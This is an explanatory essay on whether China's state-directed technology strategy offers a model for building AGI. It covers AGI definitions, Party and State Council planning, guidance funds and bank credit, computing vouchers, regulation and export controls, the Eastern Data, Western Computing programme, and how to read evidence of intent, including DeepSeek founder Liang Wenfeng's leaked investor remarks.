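# Is China's State-Directed Technology Strategy a Useful Model for Building Artificial General Intelligence?

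## What would it mean for China to be a model for building AGI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several American companies are trying to build it, mostly with private money. China's government, by contrast, publishes long-range technology plans, supports them with public money and infrastructure, founds laboratories, and expects private firms to work toward the same goals. Some analysts think other countries should learn from this. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, conclude from China's pursuit of AGI that the United States should try several technical approaches instead of relying entirely on large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots), and should back those approaches with national resources. A blunter version of the idea is that rivals must do as China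 does simply to keep up, which is also the reasoning behind calls for an American "Manhattan Project for AI".

### Who steers and who builds

In a sentence like "China is racing to AGI", "China" can refer to many different parts of the party and government. The Politburo, the Communist Party's small top leadership group, sets the political line, and Xi Jinping used its study sessions in 2018 and April 2025 to set out what he wanted from AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national policy, including the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the 2025 directive on "AI+", the initiative to use AI across industry, science, services and government. Ministries write the detailed programmes and fund projects. Provincial and city governments run their own schemes, often competing with one another.

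DeepSeek is a laboratory that grew out of the investment firm High-Flyer. Its R1 model, released in early 2025, persuaded many outsiders that a Chinese company could work close to the frontier. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is a start-up backed by Alibaba, Tencent and several state-led funds. Moonshot AI, another start-up backed by Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. The leading American laboratories are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm.

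### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is based on the work a system can do without close supervision. This idea predates OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites a 1997 definition from a discussion of international security, whose criteria included being usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

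Other definitions are based on mental abilities rather than jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. It divides these abilities into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The paper deliberately excludes physical skills and describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly proposes a taxonomy of human cognition and a way of testing systems across all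 of it.

A third approach is based on what people believe. The newsletter ChinaTalk calls people "AGI-pilled" if they think AI will likely surpass humans in essentially all relevant cognitive domains within years, not decades, and that this justifies large-scale investment. A government could want AGI and fund research on it but still not meet this definition if it expected AGI to take fifty years.

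Whether China is pursuing AGI depends on which of these standards is applied. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new laboratory, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, that is a publicly funded pursuit of AGI, at least for one institute and its sponsors. Alibaba is pursuing AGI under OpenAI's definition, since its chief executive, Eddie Wu, talks about AGI in terms of the share of human capabilities it could perform and the share of world output that goes on wages. But the central government's best-known AI target is about adoption. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. A country could meet that target using software that people supervise at every step, without building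 machines that outperform humans. On the test of belief, ChinaTalk found no clear evidence in early 2025 that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, though it quoted several company founders who clearly wanted to build it.

It is also unclear whether funding robotics counts as funding AGI. Shanghai's 2025 programme for AGI lists embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, as a subfield, so by the city's classification, money for a robotics laboratory is money for AGI. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, a robot's dexterity would add nothing to its AGI score. Robotics might still lead to AGI if machines turn out to acquire general intelligence by learning from the physical world, and *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that China supports the field partly for that reason. The official Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong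 zhineng*, does not settle the question, because it can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

Sources disagree about China's aims partly because they define AGI differently, but also because they disagree about the evidence. CSET uses a very demanding definition, AI that exceeds human cognitive skills in all domains, and still holds that China's state-sponsored pursuit of AGI continues alongside its push for practical uses. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* goes further and treats AGI as a top priority of the Party's planners. By contrast, Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, even if some companies talk about it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes a middle position, describing AGI as rising on Beijing's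 list of priorities but not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley.

### From state-directed to market-led

Development is state-directed when government sets the priorities and steers money, infrastructure and permissions towards them, even if private firms do the work. It is market-led when private firms and investors choose the goals and carry most of the cost. Every large country falls somewhere between the two. It helps to ask separately who picks the goal, who pays, and who does the work, because these can be different parties.

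China is well towards the state end. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the arrangement with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". For the government, this means planning power stations and data centres together, putting computing hubs in western provinces where land and electricity are cheaper, and telling state-linked data centres to buy domestic chips so that Chinese chipmakers have guaranteed customers. The state also controls entry to the market. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence. But the firms compete with each other and pay for much of the development themselves. High-Flyer financed DeepSeek without outside investors, at least up to early 2025, and Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years.

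The United States is well towards the market end of the scale, most obviously in its funding. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, and the laboratories chose AGI as a goal without any ministry asking them to. But the government is also involved. It restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, has issued a national AI action plan, and in November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission to use frontier models in government-backed science. It also took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and now owns stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). It may take stakes in AI laboratories next. President Trump spoke warmly in June 2026 of making the public partners in the AI boom, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg,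 2026). A month later, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a stake in the company. The United States has clearly moved towards the state-directed end of the scale, although owning part of a company is some way short of choosing its research goals.

Lu (2026), writing from a research institute in Shanghai, argues in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* that the difference is not simply one of state against market. Lu contrasts an American "model-centric" path, which concentrates resources on more capable models, with a Chinese path that treats AI as infrastructure and spreads it through the economy. This is a fair point, and it matters for anyone thinking of copying China, because who decides and what they decide are separate questions. A government could direct AI development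 towards frontier models, which would copy China's method but not its target. Or it could leave the firms alone and subsidise adoption in factories, which would be closer to copying only the target.

### The argument for copying China

Written out in full, the case for treating China as a model for building AGI has four premises:

1. The Chinese state is aiming at AGI.
2. State direction explains the progress China has made in AI.
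3. What produced that progress would also work for AGI.
4. Another country could transfer the method to its own institutions.

People argue most about China's aims, but the conclusion can hold even if it is based on a mistaken view of them, because a power station supplies a data centre equally well whatever its planners intended. Chan's testimony is a good example of how to borrow China's methods without sharing its goals. He said that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing AGI, but he still recommended that Washington speed up the supply of electricity, support open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and give university researchers more computing power. He described China as ahead on electricity and open models.

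Giving up the claim about aims makes China's record harder to apply to AGI. If Beijing has been steering towards adoption, its record is evidence about that, and anyone who wants to apply it to AGI needs a separate reason to think it carries over.

The argument is much weaker if state direction does not explain China's progress. Chan mentions other possible explanations: more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power that Chinese firms use overseas, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If these account for most of the progress, a country that copied China's plans and subsidies would have copied the wrong thing. Lu still favours state direction on general grounds: AGI needs huge sums over a long period, nobody knows which technique will succeed, and the social effects fall on everyone, so markets left alone may misallocate money and commit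 to one approach too early. That may be right, but this theoretical case would be just as strong if China had never tried state direction, so China would only illustrate it and not be a model.

The argument also fails if methods that suit a known target do not work on an unknown one. A ministry can specify a railway because people have built railways before, but experts do not agree on a definition of AGI. A country could adopt parts of China's strategy without adopting all of it. A democracy can hardly copy a ruling party that pressures banks, provinces and firms all at once, but it can copy the practice of planning power lines and data centres together.

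Even if we grant all four premises, the argument still needs a comparison, because a method can work and still work less well than the one a country already has. According to the consensus VandeHei reports, Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year, though they have been built with a fraction of the investment. The lag favors the market-led route, but China's approach may look better once the difference in investment is considered.

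The "keep up" version of the argument depends much more on China's aims, because the pressure to copy China comes from fear that it will reach AGI first. If The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) is correct, much of that pressure would go away. Some would remain, because a country might gain ground by spreading weaker AI widely, and CNAS points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence.

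### Useful for what?

China's approach might help a country build AGI faster or more safely, or it might do more for the country's wider economy. People who call the approach useful don't always say which they mean, and it could easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Lu makes strikingly modest claims about speed, crediting the American path with better chances of a breakthrough in the short run and listing unpredictable timelines for breakthroughs among China's own difficulties. CSET's advice to fund several technical routes at once is best read as insurance. If large language models stall, a country with a serious programme in embodied or brain-inspired AI is better placed than one without, but if they don't, spending on those alternatives has probably slowed that country down.

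Safety is harder to judge because it can refer to political control or to technical safeguards. A state that can hold back a chatbot for months can presumably hold back something more dangerous, and Lu counts stability and control among the strengths of the Chinese path. But according to VandeHei, China's leaders mostly fear that AI will threaten their rule, which is a different worry from AI escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. On technical safeguards, Chan cites US government testing in which Chinese models were worse than American ones at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. A country leading AI development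 could not rely on others' work in this way.

The economic case is the easiest to make. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the theory behind it: models that firms tailor to particular commercial needs will pay off sooner than frontier models, and the early gains can then fund better models and more infrastructure. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* warns that the American route could pull the whole US economy into "a giant, risky bet on AGI". Both points could be true even if China never built AGI or tried to. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, made much the same case in the op-eds that CSET was answering. They praised China for applying AI throughout society and criticised the American fixation on AGI, so they were treating China as a model for using AI rather than for building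 AGI.

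## How does the Chinese state steer AI development?

China's central leadership steers AI mostly by setting priorities for others to carry out. Ministries, provinces, banks and companies have their own reasons to do so, such as promotion, matching funds, cheap computing power or permission to release a product. The results can therefore differ a lot from the plans.

### From a plan to a local target

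Under Xi Jinping, the Communist Party has taken over much of the economic direction that government bodies used to provide. Party leaders set the goals and decide who answers to whom, and the bureaucracy works out the rest, a method officials call "top-level design". In 2023 the leadership created a Central Science and Technology Commission and a Central Financial Commission to sit above the ministries, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) for the American research organisation RAND.

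The Party's priorities then go into the Five-Year Plan, China's main national planning document. The national legislature approved the fifteenth plan in March 2026. It mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous plan, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. A mention signals that money and political favour will be available in a field, though it provides no funding itself.

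The State Council and the ministries turn these priorities into programmes. The AI+ directive of August 2025 set adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and eight other agencies issued a more detailed version for manufacturing. By 2027 they want factories to be using three to five general-purpose industrial models. They also want 1,000 industrial AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, and 500 demonstration projects in industries such as steel and pharmaceuticals. American Affairs treats these targets as a statement of direction more than a forecast. Every province has to pursue the programme, but local officials decide how.

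Ministries also use "challenge-based leadership" to address particular technical bottlenecks. A ministry publishes a list of technologies it wants, and teams receive flexible funding only after they choose a task and commit to a deadline. This method suits developing a chipmaking tool better than developing AGI, which nobody can yet specify as precisely.

Local officials carry out most of the work, and they advance by delivering visible results in favoured industries before they move to their next post. They therefore have more reason to build a data centre, which can be finished within one term, than to fund research that might take fifteen years to produce results. Xi has added broader measures of performance, but DiPippo and colleagues found that economic growth still matters most for promotion. Some of the new targets may encourage more duplicate investment. Beijing also has limited control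 over the details, because local planning and industry departments still answer mainly to local governments.

The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan was an early test of this system. Provinces and cities responded with their own strategies, research parks and subsidies. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation. The plan cannot explain the whole year's increase, because the State Council did not publish it until July 2017. Private investors, some of them foreign, also supplied a substantial part of the money.

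### Public money

Government guidance funds are public investment funds meant to draw private capital into favoured industries. A government puts in the first money and sets the priorities, and professional managers choose the companies, often alongside private investors. DiPippo and colleagues report that the number of these funds grew from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 by 2024. By 2025 their commitments exceeded 13 trillion yuan, though they had invested only about half of that. The total covers many industries besides AI, so it is a poor guide to state spending on AI.

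Many of the funds barely function. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study of 1,849 funds which found that, by 2021, only 26% had reached their target size and only about a third had made any investments. Local funds generally have to invest within their own territory, so a city without promising companies ends up backing weak ones. The best-known national fund, the semiconductor "Big Fund", has a mixed record. It reported a 125% return on its first phase between 2014 and 2019, but in 2022 investigators accused senior managers of embezzlement and of steering billions to favoured firms.

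The funds have also had short time horizons. More than half of the local ones used contracts that required start-ups to buy back their shares if they missed targets for revenue or a stock market listing, which made the investment close to a loan. A typical fund lasted six or seven years, but many companies developing difficult technologies need 12 to 15. This may matter more for AGI than the corruption, because a manager who needs the money back in seven years has good reason to choose a company with a product to sell over one doing open-ended research.

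Beijing knows about these problems. In January 2025 the State Council issued guidelines that discourage judging a fund on one failed project or one bad year, and that can protect managers from blame for losses if they researched the investment properly. Shanghai has set up a 10 billion yuan fund for futuristic industries with a 15-year horizon. But in January 2026 four national bodies introduced rules requiring officials to assess each fund's investment direction every year. Officials can send warning letters or adjust management fees if they are dissatisfied. It may be hard to encourage managers to take risks while checking every year that they have followed instructions. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to know whether the reforms are improving investment decisions.

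The national fund specifically for AI is fairly small. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, under the finance and industry ministries, started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone plans to invest over three years. The fund has more influence than its size suggests because provinces that want national money usually have to add some of their own, and local officials who have committed money need results to justify it. In March 2025 Beijing also announced a national venture capital fund that could reach 1 trillion yuan, but it covers frontier technologies in general.

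State banks have far more money than the funds. China's banks have more than 270 trillion yuan in outstanding loans, and the government can influence who gets new ones in several ways. The central bank can lend at low interest rates to commercial banks that make approved kinds of loans. In 2024 it set up a 500 billion yuan facility to do this for loans that support technological innovation and new equipment. Regulators have also required banks to increase their lending to manufacturers by at least 10% a year.

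In January 2025 the Bank of China, a large state-owned commercial bank, announced 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion at the exchange rate used above) of financing over five years for the whole AI industry, from chips to applications. This averages 200 billion yuan a year, which is large for AI but less than 0.1% of China's outstanding loans.

Not all of the trillion is equivalent to a government grant for AI research, because borrowers have to repay loans and banks prefer customers with assets and a steady income. DiPippo and colleagues found too little public data to tell whether directed credit reaches innovative firms or mostly goes to established companies that already have a relationship with a bank. They also found that many commercial firms pay for new investment out of their profits, while loans matter more in capital-intensive industries. So the Bank of China's money will probably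 do more for data centres and chip factories than for research on new kinds of AI.

Cash subsidies reported by China's listed non-financial companies fell from about 240 billion yuan in 2022 to 182 billion in 2025. Local governments used to raise much of their revenue by selling land to property developers, and the property slump has left them short of money. Beijing has turned to instructions such as lending quotas and purchasing rules, which shift the cost to banks and companies. This helps explain why the US Chamber of Commerce, in its preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026), describes state intervention as broader than ever even as reported subsidies fall.

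### Computing vouchers and state laboratories

Cities also subsidise AI companies through computing vouchers. A company rents processors in a data centre to train a model, and the local government pays part of the bill. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, began encouraging vouchers in December 2023. Cities now compete over how generous they are, as these rates from American Affairs show:

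| City | Share of the cost that the city covers |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 40% on Chinese-made computing hardware, 30% on foreign hardware |
| Shanghai | 80% of the fees for training a model |
| Shenzhen | 50% for established firms, up to 60% for start-ups |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60% |

Beijing's voucher scheme subsidizes start-ups' computing and creates demand for domestic chips. On a computing bill of 1 million yuan, the city pays 400,000 yuan if the start-up uses Chinese hardware but only 300,000 if it uses foreign hardware. Hangzhou similarly rewards other choices, paying a company 1 million yuan for making a model's parameters public and 5 million for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use.

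A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. That is useful to a small company adapting an existing model, but would cover only a tiny part of the cost of training a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far).

In state-backed laboratories, the government has more say over the research itself. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city of Beijing. In 2021 it released WuDao 2.0, then one of the world's largest models, with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) works on human-like agents and is sceptical that larger language models alone will produce them. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a national-level institute, works on both AI development and safety.

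Many newer laboratories combine government, universities and business. Zhejiang province, its main university and Alibaba jointly founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017, and Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Laboratory has a national designation but gets money from the province and the city. These institutes let the state support research with no foreseeable product, which the guidance funds do badly. Private companies can also benefit from the institutes' work. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the WuDao project, also co-founded Zhipu, so a private company's models may have benefited from a public laboratory's research.

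### Permission to release and permission to export

The state can also slow companies down or stop them. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began requiring companies to register the algorithms they use to recommend content online. Its main worry was that personalised feeds would displace the Party's preferred news. The registry later became the basis for regulating chatbots.

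Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company has to assess the service's security, file information about the model with the regulator and wait for clearance. In April 2023 the regulator proposed requiring training data and outputs to meet a standard of "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars objected publicly and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly, and the final rules of July 2023 were noticeably softer. The second agency to sign them was the NDRC, whose job is economic growth. The rules have a large gap as a check on AGI development, because they cover only services for the public. A company can still train a powerful model and use it internally without this clearance.

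The Carnegie Endowment sees this as part of a cycle in which China's leaders loosen the rules and pursue growth when they feel technologically weak, then tighten control when they feel strong. They cracked down on technology companies from 2020, when Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition, and eased off after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the economy slowed. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored their confidence, but the economy was still weak, so they now have reason both to tighten control and to loosen it. The theory fits the history well, but four periods in eight years are limited evidence.

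In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on ethics reviews for AI research and technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The wider review system makes institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own work. China still has no comprehensive AI law. The legislature included one in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* found that no official draft had been published.

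The biggest new restriction is on exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. They would ban exports of 14 and require permission for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work.

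For other large models, Rong (荣) (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, describes several thresholds. Exporting a model's core technology would need permission if the model met any one of these:

- developers used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

The draft also sets thresholds for agents, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once or choosing correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90% of the time.

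These thresholds come with wide exemptions. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. According to Rong (荣), the controls would apply to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 because it has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed. Rong's other example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is smaller but ranks in the world's top ten. It would be exempt because DeepSeek has already published its parameters. The rules would mainly affect companies that want to transfer ownership of secret technology, license it abroad, or install an unpublished model on computers overseas.

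Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, although the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reported that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had registered, released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the same account as promising that companies could continue selling their products "as usual". State media have an interest in reassuring customers, but two clearances within a week suggest that Beijing is not trying to stop exports altogether and that it now gets notice of some open releases before they happen.

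The Chinese state has blocked a foreign purchase of an AI company even after the company moved abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks of the news. In April 2026 the NDRC prohibited the purchase, and by August Manus had abandoned the deal. New rules on overseas investment took effect in July, so companies now face controls on moving people and ownership abroad as well as technology.

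The commerce ministry gave national security, misuse and keeping AI "under human control" as reasons for the draft. Competition with the United States is probably another. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Washington has used similar powers. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026) reports that in June it asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, a restriction it later lifted. Such export controls are therefore not unique to China's system, though few governments could make a company that has already left the country cancel its own sale.

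### From Beijing to Guizhou: the national computing network

In 2022, the NDRC launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to connect China's western computing hubs with the coastal cities, where most of the country's AI companies are. It planned eight national hubs with ten clusters of data centres. A start-up in Shanghai would be able to train its model on machines in Inner Mongolia, which would gain investment and tax revenue. This is about as close as China's AI policy comes to traditional central planning, because the programme assigns different functions to different places.

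Guizhou, a mountainous and historically poor province in the southwest, is the best example of the programme's success. It has no important AI companies or research base, but it has cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate that lowers the cost of cooling. It now has more than fifty data centres. The Gui'an New Area, a development zone, contains more than 26 large ones, and demand for them in early 2025 was over six times that of a year earlier. To power them, the local power bureau built five substations and 130 dedicated transmission lines, and began building a larger substation that will add four gigawatts. In the United States, permits and grid connections for comparable projects can take up to a decade, according to American Affairs.

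The result is less impressive as a source of computing power for frontier AI. American Affairs estimates that Guizhou's total AI computing capacity equals about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what the American company xAI has at a single site in Memphis. Guizhou's machines are also spread over many data centres, which makes it harder to use them for one very large training run. The province solved its land and electricity problems, but planning could not overcome the shortage of advanced chips that American export controls had caused.

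It is also unclear how much of Guizhou's success comes from the plan. American Affairs first credits central planning with forcing western provinces to specialise, but later says these provinces found their roles because of their natural resources, without instructions from Beijing. The second explanation seems to fit Guizhou better, because the province was attracting data centres well before 2022, including one Apple announced in 2017. Beijing probably sped up a development that already made economic sense, and helped most by providing the connections between provinces that no single province could build.

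Elsewhere, local incentives worked against the plan. Mayors could see that Beijing wanted computing power, and a new data centre was an easy achievement to point to. Cities offered vouchers to attract customers to their own centres, and local funds had to invest in their own area even if it had no AI companies. As a result, places without Guizhou's electricity or Shanghai's customers also built data centres. In July 2025 Xi complained that local officials always proposed the same few things, including AI and computing power, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

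Some of the money and machines ended up idle. The State Council had already warned local funds in January 2025 about duplication, overcapacity and idle capital in regions without viable projects. The size of the problem is uncertain because there are few good public figures on how many processors are unused. Idle capacity is especially wasteful when advanced chips are hard to get, and a laboratory that needs tens of thousands of them in one place gains little from small, half-empty centres in a dozen cities. Chan, Smith and colleagues also singled out the inefficient allocation of AI chips as an example of waste in *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, RAND's 2025 study of the industry from chips to applications.

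The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan makes a "unified national market" a core objective. Provinces are supposed to follow the same rules on procurement and competition, which would make it harder for them to outbid each other with subsidies or protect local firms. In March 2026 the State Council announced a national list of subsidies that local governments may not offer. The new rules for guidance funds also list what the funds should and should not invest in.

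These measures address the right problem, but local governments still do much of the enforcing. The offices that review whether a subsidy is fair report to the same local leaders who want to offer it. DiPippo and colleagues argue that Beijing would need to take direct control of those offices to enforce the new market rules more strictly. Until then, a shortage of money may restrain local governments more than the plan does. However, local experiments produced some of China's earlier industrial successes, and stricter central control could suppress useful experiments along with wasteful ones.

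### Where direction ends

Private firms make most of China's leading models, partly by design. DiPippo and colleagues describe a division of labour in which state-owned companies dominate capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries, while Beijing leaves fast-moving ones such as AI, electric vehicles and drones to private firms. Chan and colleagues conclude that innovation at private companies has driven most of the growth in Chinese AI, and that state support has made the industry more competitive.

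The state keeps some influence inside ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies through "golden shares", which are stakes of 1% to 2% that state bodies have bought in businesses these companies own. The stakes are worth little financially, but they can come with a board seat and a veto. They are well suited to blocking things the Party dislikes but much less useful for getting engineers to make discoveries, and a veto over content does not let the state choose which model a company trains next.

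Companies also learn to describe their plans in terms the government favours, because this helps them get money and permits. A company that wants to build AGI can describe its work as support for AI+, and one with no interest in AGI can mention it in a grant application. Officials then receive reports of progress on their priorities, even though companies may not have changed what they do.

The provinces also compete with one another for companies and engineers, and they back different kinds of AI depending on their existing industries. Shenzhen, with its electronics factories and suppliers, promotes robots, while Beijing has many of the model developers and Guizhou sells computing power. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not yet settled on one approach to advanced AI and is supporting several. This may be sensible when nobody knows which approach will work, but it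 means China has never put its whole system behind a single route to AGI, so nobody knows how well the system would do at that.

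## How can outsiders tell what China is aiming for?

Companies tailor their grant applications to what officials want to hear, so outsiders can't use the applications to tell which companies really want to build AGI. Useful evidence is anything a company or ministry probably wouldn't have produced unless it had that goal.

### Ranking the evidence

This table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. Evidence is weaker the more likely it would be to appear even if the people concerned were not aiming for AGI.

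| Evidence | How likely without the goal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers' impressions | Very likely | Enthusiasm for AI looks much the same whatever its purpose |
| Executives' public statements | Likely | Talk of AGI is free and attracts investors, staff and officials |
| Leaked remarks | Fairly likely | The speaker did not choose to publish them, but still had an audience to please |
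| Official texts | Fairly likely | Planners list many goals, often in vague words |
| Published research | Less likely | It takes years of work, though the same work may serve other purposes |
| Budgets | Unlikely | Money for AGI can't go elsewhere, though officials can stretch the label |
| Use of scarce chips | Least likely | A chip that is training a new model can't serve paying customers |

The order is a rule of thumb. An official text with a deadline, a budget and a responsible ministry is much stronger evidence of intent than one that mentions AGI among forty other technologies. Even the use of chips doesn't prove that a company is aiming for AGI, because one that only wanted a better chatbot would also train large models.

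A firm's announcement that it prioritises AGI is weak evidence if many firms without that priority would announce the same thing. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 out of 100 AI firms prioritise AGI, so an outsider who knows nothing else about a firm gives it a 30% chance of doing so. Suppose also that 90% of these firms would announce the priority publicly, and that 60% of the others would too, because it helps them raise money. Then 27 of the 30 make the announcement, and so do 42 of the other 70. Of those 69 firms, 27 prioritise AGI, or about 39%, so the announcement raises the outsider's estimate by only nine percentage points.

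Now suppose the outsider sees a firm do something expensive that 60% of firms with the priority would do, but only 10% of the others. That gives 18 firms with the priority and 7 without it, so the chance that this firm has the priority rises to 18 in 25, or 72%. An action that someone without the goal would be unlikely to pay for is called a costly signal.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence (here 30 to 70) by the probability of the evidence if the goal is present, divided by its probability if the goal is absent. The announcement multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and the costly act multiplies them by 60/10, or 6. Firms that prioritise AGI are more likely to make the announcement than to take the costly act, but the act is much better evidence because so few other firms would take it.

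### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public. In May 2026, when the company was raising outside money for the first time, he spent nearly four hours in an online meeting with investors. A transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in the newspaper National Business Daily, includes long extracts.

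In the extracts, Liang calls AGI DeepSeek's only main line of work and describes the products it sells to consumers and businesses as by-products of its research. He sets out progress as a series of steps. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the step for 2026 is agents. After that he wants continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as an employee does. He expects a model with this ability to do almost everything people can do, including developing its own successor, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The last step is robots that can do housework.

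Liang blames the gap with the United States almost entirely on computing power. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a longer selection of quotations, quotes him as putting DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He says that training a model as large as the biggest foreign ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting research. DeepSeek could not afford that even if it spent 50 billion yuan. He is much vaguer about time, saying that China is 12 months behind, or 12 to 18, or 6 to 12, and then that it is two years behind with a twentieth of the computing power. He thinks Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones at home within the year, but adds that this "is still not AGI".

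Liang Wenfeng may not have said everything attributed to him. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, examined the 42-page PDF of the remarks. According to a note in the file, software transcribed an audio recording named "deepseek 0520.m4a" and AI then tidied the text. Nobody marked who was speaking, and some names and numbers may be wrong, according to the note. The file gives its compilation date as 16 July. On the night of 22 July, in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么* (2026), the Chinese outlet elsewhere published 52 remarks gathered from several sources and warned that some of the wording might differ from the original. The PDF began circulating at about the same time.

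An institutional investor in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were genuine. DeepSeek did not answer the reporters' questions. A few days later, *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026) said the company had not officially confirmed the document. *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) still treated it as unconfirmed on 22 October.

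姚 could not find a public copy of the recording, so outsiders can't check the wording or the figures. Some of the text is clearly garbled. Liang describes cutting the price of a model called "DDCP", which 凤凰网科技 prints as "DCP". Elsewhere he talks of training a model as large as "AI", probably because the transcription software misheard a company's name.

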